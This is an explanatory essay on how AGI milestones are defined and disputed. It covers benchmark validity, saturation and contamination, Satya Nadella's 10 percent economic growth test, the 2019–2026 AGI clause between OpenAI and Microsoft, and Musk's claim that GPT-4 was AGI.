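# How AGI milestones are defined and disputed, and the charge of benchmark hacking

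## What an AGI milestone is and how one can be defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at about human level or above. Beyond that, people dispute how broad the ability must be, which humans to compare it with, and who should judge whether a system qualifies. An AGI milestone is the point at which someone declares, or has promised in advance to declare, that such a system exists. The declaration is meaningful only if the speaker has a criterion, a condition that must hold first. Proposed criteria range from a score on a set of puzzles to an amount of profit, and a system can meet one while falling far short of another.

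### The term and its best-known definition

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, which warned that automated factories could set off arms races. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

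The phrase did not catch on. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and says Gubrud's paper came to light only some years later. He also had doubts about the name, since no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

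At that time, only a small group of outsiders used the term. Companies and investors adopted it later, and by September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, it had influenced trillions of dollars of investment. Musser argues in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning shifted over time, and that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but current systems still lack faculties that others treat as essential.

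The most frequently cited definition of AGI comes from the Charter that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, and "outperform humans" means that matching them is not enough. "Economically valuable work" makes the test economic rather than psychological. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), for example, missed this shift and paraphrased the goal as machines smarter than people.

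*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that the wording does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) asks whether the system has to beat the best human at the task, an average one, or one picked at random. Google's definition requires only that AI be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, so AI does not have to outperform humans and the tasks do not need economic value. OpenAI has lately been less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

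### Five families of criteria

*Test performance.* A high score on a chosen test counts as the milestone or as a warning that the milestone is near. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the AI must work out as it plays. Semafor reported that the foundation behind it expects the test to give warning when true AGI arrives. Top models scored below 1 percent when the test came out in spring 2026.

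*Economic effect.* These milestones use jobs or money as evidence. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say "transformative AI" has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The Charter's definition doesn't quite fit this family, because a system could be able to outperform people at most work long before anyone hired it to.

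An AGI milestone can be defined by a *cognitive profile*, a set of scores for separate abilities. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a theory of human intelligence from psychology to split general ability into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and graded models on each. Separate scores show when a model has a weak memory even if its reasoning is strong.

*Expert verdict.* Under the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in 2025, independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. An arrangement like this settles who decides whether AGI has been reached, but not what criteria they should use.

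*Effect on AI research.* On this view, AI reaches the milestone when it can do all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. Each improved system could then speed up the development of the next, which is why Anthropic's safety policy treats autonomous AI research as a threshold for stricter precautions.

Fletcher and Vu Khan call the companies' definitions political instruments because each one draws attention to what the company sells and delays awkward questions about everything else. That seems fair, though it does not make any of the definitions wrong.

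### What a benchmark score can and cannot support

Most of these criteria rely in some way on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple one is GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. A problem in its style might read, "A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each and spends $9 on flour. How much money is left?" A model that answers 27 gets the mark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate the ability a benchmark is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (the word problems) and the metric (an exact match with the right answer). A benchmark can mislead if the task doesn't test the ability well or the metric doesn't score the task accurately.

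**Harness.** Every test of a model runs through a harness, the software that determines what information the model receives and retains and which tools it can use. For the baker problem, the harness determines whether the model has a calculator, whether it may try again, and whether "27 dollars" counts as "27". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable models. It cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness.

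*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion, because no harness led consistently in its experiments, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another. It also points out that nobody had measured whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one. So it is hard to say that any harness is better in general. But both papers give grounds for attributing a score to a particular model in a particular harness, while announcements usually credit the model alone.

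**Saturation.** A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating the comparison, it calculates the standard error as if the test had only the square root of its actual number of problems. Suppose the best model solves 97 percent of 1,000 baker problems and the fifth-best solves 95 percent. The test is treated as having about 32 problems, so the standard error is about 4.9 points, R is 0.41 and the index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation.

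By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were highly saturated. Without the discount, the index in the baker example falls from 0.85 to about 0.005, which is almost no saturation. When they removed the discount from their data, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The estimate that about half are highly saturated therefore depends heavily on the discount. Saturation also isn't always a problem, because on a good test it may mean that the models have mastered the task.

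**Contamination** is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the baker problem was in that data, the answer 27 is much weaker evidence of ability. One way to check for contamination is to write a new test of equal difficulty. Researchers did this for GSM8K with 1,000 new problems, matched to the originals on the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and that models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. Frontier models, the most advanced of the time, showed little or no gap. Contamination was therefore real, but it does not explain the best scores on this test.

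**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Even if the model has never seen the baker question and answers it correctly, we still have to ask what ability that shows. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

A simple check is to alter the problem in ways that should not trouble anyone who understands it, such as mentioning the flour before the loaves. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) collects earlier results. In 2024, reordering the premises cut accuracy by more than 30 percent, and adding a single clause cut it by up to 65 percent. In the paper's own tests, changes of format and phrasing had little effect on stronger models. That objection has therefore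 weakened, but inferring general intelligence from school maths still requires a separate argument.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. One possible remedy is to pool many tests and look for the ability behind them all. Kearns (2026) tried the standard statistical method for this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and found that the "ability" it extracted was largely a proxy for model size.

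### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A published AGI test is a very clear target. Developers don't have to cheat for this to happen. They try many methods, keep the ones that raise the score, and after some years have a set of methods that suits the test unusually well. Bean and colleagues regard this as contamination in effect, even if no test question leaks.

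The data are consistent with that account but don't prove it. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample of 60 benchmarks, 42.9 percent of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. That difference is too small to be statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

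Benchmark hacking means raising or choosing scores so that they suggest more ability than the system has. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the phrase to self-declared AGI milestones in general. Criteria that avoid benchmarks can also encourage companies to misrepresent their systems. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that a threshold written into a contract can reward delay and vagueness, so it may push a company to understate what it has built.

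### Ability, use and breadth

Two people can disagree about AGI because one is talking about what a system can do and the other about how widely people use it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. The gap may well be shorter for AI, since software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Even so, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

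People also often confuse generality with level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. It would find the baker's $27 instantly if someone typed in the sum, but it can't interpret the story. Early language models were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues on this basis that AGI arrived with the language models of a few years ago, whereas many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI well beyond the best humans in most or all fields.

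### What can depend on a declaration

Contracts can depend on an AGI milestone. Leaked documents showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had at one time tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and Elon Musk has argued in court filings against OpenAI that its GPT-4 models already qualified as AGI. Share prices can also depend on a milestone, because investors have committed so much money in the expectation of AGI.

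Some safety commitments are also tied to AGI. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. No one can judge whether that condition is met without first deciding what AGI is.

Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for a 50 percent chance of the full automation of labour.

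## Nadella's test of 10 percent economic growth

Nadella made his remark about benchmark hacking in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in Patel's *Satya Nadella* (2025). Patel pointed out that Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI and that, at the current pace, this would reach $130 billion in about four years. He asked what the company would do with all that machine intelligence. Nadella replied that GDP growth had to come first, and that since people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, it ought to produce similar growth. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said, and he named a world economy growing at 10 percent as the real benchmark.

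### What Nadella proposed

Nadella used the number loosely. Moments earlier he had listed 10 percent, then 7 percent, then 5 percent for developed countries after inflation. These are different tests. If rich countries produce 60 percent of world output and grow at 5 percent, the rest would have to grow at 17.5 percent for world output to grow at 10 percent. He also confused the baseline by describing developed countries as growing at 2 percent, or about zero after inflation, when headline growth rates already exclude inflation.

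Nadella also set no minimum period, and short bursts of growth can have many causes. American GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. A poor country can sustain 10 percent growth for much longer by catching up with richer ones, as China did for about three decades. So the test only makes sense when applied over several years to the whole world or to countries that are already rich.

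Patel noted that 10 percent growth in a $100 trillion world economy would add $10 trillion a year, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella accepted the logic but said that supply and demand have to match eventually. He watches what customers pay to run models, because that revenue shows whether past capital spending has turned into current demand. He also expected the industry to overbuild. In this context, the growth test is as much advice to investors as a definition of AGI. Nadella thought the big winners would be the industries that use AI, so the test should measure their gains.

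In a second interview with Patel in November 2025, Nadella gave a longer timeline. He said the Industrial Revolution produced visible growth only after about 70 years of diffusion, and that this time the whole process might take 20 or 25 years. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* bases its claim on one of his answers, but his position in February was narrower. When Patel asked whether anything would ever automate all cognitive labour, Nadella objected that cognitive labour isn't a fixed quantity. Once AI agents sort his email, for example, supervising them becomes new work. If he is right, nobody can confirm AGI by checking a list of today's tasks, which may be why he preferred to look at economic output.

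### How much AI 10 percent growth would take

An economy that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 23 years at 3 percent, roughly the world's recent rate, and about 7 years at 10 percent. After 25 years, an economy growing at 3 percent is about twice its original size, while one growing at 10 percent is nearly eleven times as large as when it started.

Very capable AI could fall well short of Nadella's test of 10 percent growth. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks worth 20 percent of GDP. The economy can then do the same work with 10 percent less labour and equipment. If the freed resources are just as productive elsewhere, output rises by about 11 percent (1/0.9 = 1.11). Spread over a decade, that adds about one percentage point a year, raising world growth from 3 percent to about 4 percent.

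Making those tasks free raises output by only 25 percent, or about 2.3 percentage points a year for ten years, because the other 80 percent of the economy costs as much as before.

We can also work backwards from 10 percent growth. Over ten years, growth of 10 percent a year multiplies output by 2.59, while growth of 3 percent multiplies it by 1.34. AI has to supply the difference, a factor of 1.93. To do that through cost savings alone, it would have to take over about 48 percent of all work, by value, at no cost.

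This rule is rough and suits small changes better than large ones. It leaves out new products, the extra investment that higher returns attract, and the possibility that AI speeds up invention. People who expect explosive growth usually expect it to come from faster invention, so they would not accept the 48 percent figure as it stands.

Still, Patel reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He told Nadella that 10 percent growth probably depends on "something like AGI", because tens of trillions of dollars of new value is close to the world's total wages, which he put at around $60 trillion. Passing the test therefore seems to require something close to AGI, which Nadella was reluctant to define. Reaching 10 percent growth would be strong evidence of very capable AI, though falling short would be only weak evidence against it.

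### Transformative AI

Forecasters had a similar criterion long before Nadella's interview. Sarma and colleagues trace the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this measurable, forecasters often define it as either a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

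The growth version is much more demanding than Nadella's. Ten times 3 percent is 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy about every two and a half years. Nadella asked for growth to a little more than triple. Even that goes beyond his own historical comparison, since Britain's growth never came close to 10 percent a year during the Industrial Revolution.

The automation version is easier to meet, and AI could meet it without passing either growth test. Ben Mann, for example, sets the threshold for transformative AI at half of all jobs, weighted by pay. By Patel's figure for wages, half of all pay is about 30 percent of world output. If AI did all of that work for free, growth by the rule above would be about 6.7 percent a year for a decade, which would change most people's lives but fall short of 10 percent.

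Karnofsky's definition and Nadella's test also differ in purpose. Karnofsky's definition concerns consequences, so a narrow system that made energy almost free might satisfy it. Nadella offered growth as a replacement for AGI milestones, and this treats a system's ability and the consequences of that ability as the same thing.

### Why growth comes late

The main objection to the test is that it gives no warning. If a system that could do any office job appeared tomorrow, growth would not reach 10 percent until the late 2040s, by Nadella's own estimate of 20 to 25 years.

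AI models have already become much more capable without a matching change in economic output. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. In the Federal Reserve's data for *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), this length was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the month of Nadella's remark. By the end of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. That is about seventy times the figure for GPT-4, but nobody claims that economic growth has even doubled as a result.

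Part of the delay comes from the way organisations work. Nadella described how a multinational company used to prepare its forecasts by circulating faxes and memos, perhaps finishing just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email sped this up only because people changed the whole process. He expects sales, finance and supply chains to be reorganised just as slowly.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve note behind those data, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) give a related reason. Experiments consistently find that AI tools make people more productive, but they usually measure a single task, such as how fast a programmer writes code. If a company's reviewers, testers and customers keep to their old pace, faster coding adds little to what the company sells. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI and found that productivity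 trends in all three had been fairly steady over time. They also note that firms' use of AI remains shallow even where many report using it.

The law is another obstacle, and Nadella called it possibly the biggest. He said that today a human has to accept liability for whatever an AI system does, and that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse. Patel replied that some countries might be more permissive than others. If so, two countries with identical models could get different results on the growth test because their courts treat liability differently.

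How much the delay matters depends on what the milestone is for. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to effects already visible in the labour market, but that safety and security measures should be based on capability, since a dangerous system can do harm long before most firms have adopted it. That seems right to me, and it makes 10 percent growth a reasonable trigger for tax reform but a terrible one for safety precautions. The delay may shrink, because capable systems could help deploy themselves.

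### What GDP leaves out and what it counts

GDP measures what people pay for. Someone who avoids a $300 legal bill by asking a free chatbot to check a contract is better off, but measured GDP may fall by $300. Soto and colleagues describe a similar problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue, so a drop in prices can distort the result. AI could therefore do a lot of good that growth figures don't capture.

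Undermeasurement seems unlikely to hide 10 percent growth, though. If the world economy grew 10 percent a year while the statistics showed 3, they would miss about $7 trillion of new value in the first year, and more each year after that.

GDP can also err in the opposite direction, because it counts the construction of data centres whether or not the systems inside them are any good. Imports limit this effect within one country. Suppose an American company buys a $1 million rack of servers from Taiwan and pays local electricians $100,000 to install it. Investment rises by $1.1 million, but statisticians subtract the $1 million of imports, so American GDP rises by only $100,000. World GDP rises by the full $1.1 million, because the servers count towards Taiwan's GDP as exports. Nadella's global version of the test is therefore more exposed to a building boom than a national one.

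Even so, the data center boom is far too small to lift world growth to 10 percent by itself. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* cites a forecast by the consultancy Capital Economics that the largest cloud companies will double their spending to around $800 billion in 2026. That increase of $400 billion is about 0.4 percent of a $100 trillion world economy. Raising growth from 3 to 10 percent through construction alone would take an increase of $7 trillion in a single year, and a larger increase the next year to keep growth at 10 percent.

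The best argument for Nadella's test is that a developer can't manipulate GDP the way it can manipulate a benchmark result, by choosing a favourable harness, running the benchmark many times and publishing the best score. Government statisticians compile GDP from the activity of millions of firms and households, most of which have no stake in whether anyone declares AGI. Nadella had a stake in how AGI was defined because of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, but he couldn't have changed the GDP figure either.

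### The figures for 2026

By this standard AGI has not arrived. The fastest recent growth in the United States came in the third quarter of 2026, when output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and growth in those three months was about 1.1 percent. These rates vary widely from quarter to quarter, and a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows just 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025.

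The government had first estimated 3.4 percent, and Brown attributes the upward revision to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment grew at a 21.8 percent rate. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to the quarter's growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. On that accounting, nearly all of the 4.3 percent came from elsewhere, although Chinn's figures don't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations.

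Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how large the economy would be without the boom. He ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra data-centre spending since mid-2024, assuming that 75 percent of it went on imports. In the model, the boom raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman stresses that this is just one model. Capital Economics, whose estimates CBS News also reports, gives a higher estimate, crediting AI investment with about 0.3 percentage points of growth in 2025 and roughly the same in 2026. Both estimates put the contribution at a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

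Others think these accounts understate AI's effect. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) suggests that AI investment may matter more to the economy than the headline statistics imply. ColoradoBiz reports that economists still disagree about how to treat the imported equipment, and warns that political and corporate leaders may pick whichever numbers suit them. AI's share of GDP is therefore easy to exaggerate, even though GDP itself is hard to fake. A threshold as high as 10 percent avoids much of this problem, because it is difficult to think of anything else that could make the whole world grow so fast for years. At 4 or 5 percent, whether the test had been met would depend on how much of the growth was credited to AI.

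Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is changing how much people can produce. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable. Soto and colleagues think the steady trends across industries suggest that gains on single tasks are not adding up to gains across the economy. They would treat a widening gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI as possible early evidence of a change, though those industries may have been diverging anyway.

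## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI began licensing its technology to Microsoft on terms that excluded AGI, so declaring that AGI existed could end some of Microsoft's rights. This AGI clause was still in force when Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025. The companies rewrote it several times before apparently dropping it in April 2026.

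### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product to cover its costs would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company could license any given technology but was not obliged to.

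The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, which became public only in 2026, in an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes this definition, which puts the Charter's wording into the singular. An AI that did most jobs slightly better than the people who hold them would meet the contract's definition without being a world expert in anything.

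In 2023, as VentureBeat reported, OpenAI said that the six directors of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

The clause suited OpenAI's unusual structure, which capped investors' profits and kept the nonprofit in control. A 2018 term sheet, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, included a warning to investors that money might not matter much in a "post-AGI world". The cap was generous, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. Internal emails in GeekWire's account of the court documents show that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted it was much of a constraint, since it was larger than 90 percent of public companies.

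OpenAI's board had the formal power to end Microsoft's claim to the company's most valuable technology by declaring AGI, so Microsoft had good reason to want that declaration late. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and a board that declared AGI early would have risked losing its main backer. Microsoft had also supplied 85 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm, which gave it a veto over major decisions such as a restructuring.

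### $100 billion in profit

The companies signed a new agreement in 2023, the year Microsoft committed a further $10 billion. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on the agreement's definition of AGI, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the key passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors. That total was about $100 billion.

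The phrase "only when" makes $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one, though many people took it to mean that reaching that profit would count as AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's. On that account, a system had to meet both.

Profit alone would be a poor criterion for AGI, because a narrow product can be extremely profitable. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising.

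Profit is also a poor necessary condition for AGI. Suppose an AI could do office work worth $1 trillion a year. A sole seller might charge half that and make an enormous profit. If three companies had equally good systems, competition could push the price down towards the cost of running them, leaving almost no profit even though the AI would be just as capable. A general system that its developer gave away, or used only for its own research, would earn nothing directly.

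The phrase "ability to generate" might cover those last two cases, since a free system could perhaps have made $100 billion if its owner had charged for it. But then someone has to estimate the profits of a business that doesn't exist. Fletcher and Vu Khan also ask whether the AI itself has to create the new value. If ordinary accounting is enough, they argue, the condition only gives Microsoft a period in which to benefit, perhaps about ten years.

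The condition makes much more sense as a way to protect investors. OpenAI could not declare AGI until its technology could earn enough to pay its earliest backers in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the money. The $100 billion also covered other early investors, so the two figures measure different things, but they are close enough to suggest that the threshold had more to do with returns than with intelligence.

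Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI could still decide alone whether it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it might declare this prematurely. The condition should have removed most of that fear, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, but perhaps the word "ability" left enough room for an early declaration. Accounts conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose. GeekWire reports that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, but The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030 in any case.

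### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. It needed Microsoft's approval, and had to get it before the end of the year to secure a large investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. This put Microsoft in a strong position to renegotiate. The deal of October 2025 gave Microsoft about 27 percent of the new company, worth around $135 billion. It also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

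OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, listed terms that ended at different points:

| Right, payment or limit | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | 2032, even if AGI came first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and the exclusive sale of programmers' access to the models through its Azure cloud | AGI |
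| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Verification by the panel, or 2030 if that came first |
| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Verification by the panel |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Declaration of AGI |

Microsoft could no longer lose the models, but a lot of money still depended on AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the revenue share at roughly 20 percent, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. At that level, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion a year. Microsoft would have lost those payments, but its 27 percent stake in OpenAI might have gained up to 27 cents in value for each dollar OpenAI kept.

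Under the announced terms, the expert panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. The panel therefore guarded against a premature declaration, which was Microsoft's worry, but it could not intervene if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet about it.

Neither company published the panel's members, criteria or procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake still controlled the decision. It also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before signing a deal that relied on it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* was more sympathetic to using outside experts, because a declaration could move financial markets, but asked who would choose them.

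Who appointed the panel could have decided the outcome. If each company had appointed half the members, a tied vote might have kept the revenue share in place. If OpenAI had appointed all of them, the panel would have given Microsoft little protection.

Even a neutral panel would have needed to know what to measure. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can judge performance at economically valuable work without deploying the system, and what happens if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. Suppose an AI beat professional accountants in a trial but the law still required a human to sign the accounts. A panel could then count accounting as work the AI had mastered only if it judged by the trial rather than by actual practice.

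### The 2026 revisions

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their deal still stood. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. The rights and payments in the table therefore still depended on AGI, and the companies' interests were the same as before. The statement shows that the contract contained a definition, but not whether that definition was the Charter's wording, the version with the profit condition, or something newer.

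Two months later the companies changed the terms. Microsoft announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026) that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud company. It would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

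OpenAI became free to sell elsewhere and got a limit on what it owed. In return, Microsoft got payments that OpenAI could not stop by declaring AGI. Those payments no longer gave either company a reason to care who could declare AGI, or to want an early or late declaration.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is dead, adding "as far as I can tell". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Field is more definite in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

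That conclusion is strongly supported for the revenue share, which now has a fixed end date, and for the exclusive licence, which has ended. It is less certain for OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft could use them until the panel verified AGI or 2030. The April announcement covers only models and products, and mentions neither the research methods nor the panel. Unless the companies also changed those terms privately, a verified declaration before 2030 could still end Microsoft's right to use the research methods.

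### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. Musk (2024) tried to use the AGI clause against OpenAI in a *Complaint* filed in a San Francisco court that February. He argued that Microsoft's licence of September 2020 covered only pre-AGI technology, that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He asked the court to rule that both GPT-4 and Q*, a model that OpenAI was rumoured to be developing, were AGI.

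Much of Musk's evidence was test scores. GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants. It had also scored 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers. Musk also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who thought GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

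None of this shows that GPT-4 met the definition in the 2019 contract. Passing a bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer, and METR's estimate that GPT-4 could complete only software tasks that take people about four minutes suggests that it was far from highly autonomous. The researchers' description of GPT-4 as an incomplete version of AGI is also weak evidence, since an incomplete version may not be AGI.

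Musk had a stronger argument about who would decide whether AGI had been reached. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days while most of the directors left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked the replacements, and that the new board would keep postponing a finding of AGI because Microsoft profited from the delay. Text messages published later give the allegation some support. According to GeekWire, Nadella and his colleagues vetted possible directors with Altman and rejected some of them, even though Microsoft had no seat on the board. The messages show that Microsoft influenced appointments, but not that anyone suppressed a finding of AGI.

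Musk also had an interest in the answer, because a ruling in his favour would have taken a competitor's best model away from its biggest customer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company.

Musk withdrew this case in June 2024 and filed a separate one in federal court that August. According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, the new suit extended the claim to two successors of GPT-4. OpenAI (2025) responded in April 2025 with an answer and counterclaims that described AGI as AI with the ability to outperform humans. That wording is looser than the contract's because it doesn't specify which tasks count. OpenAI also said that Musk had quit because the other founders refused to give him control or merge the company into Tesla.

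No court ever decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. The Information observed that at the spring 2026 trial, AGI was everywhere in the case but hardly anyone discussed it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that this was not a technical case. The issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donated money for the purpose people gave it for. She also barred both sides from discussing the dangers of AGI in detail.

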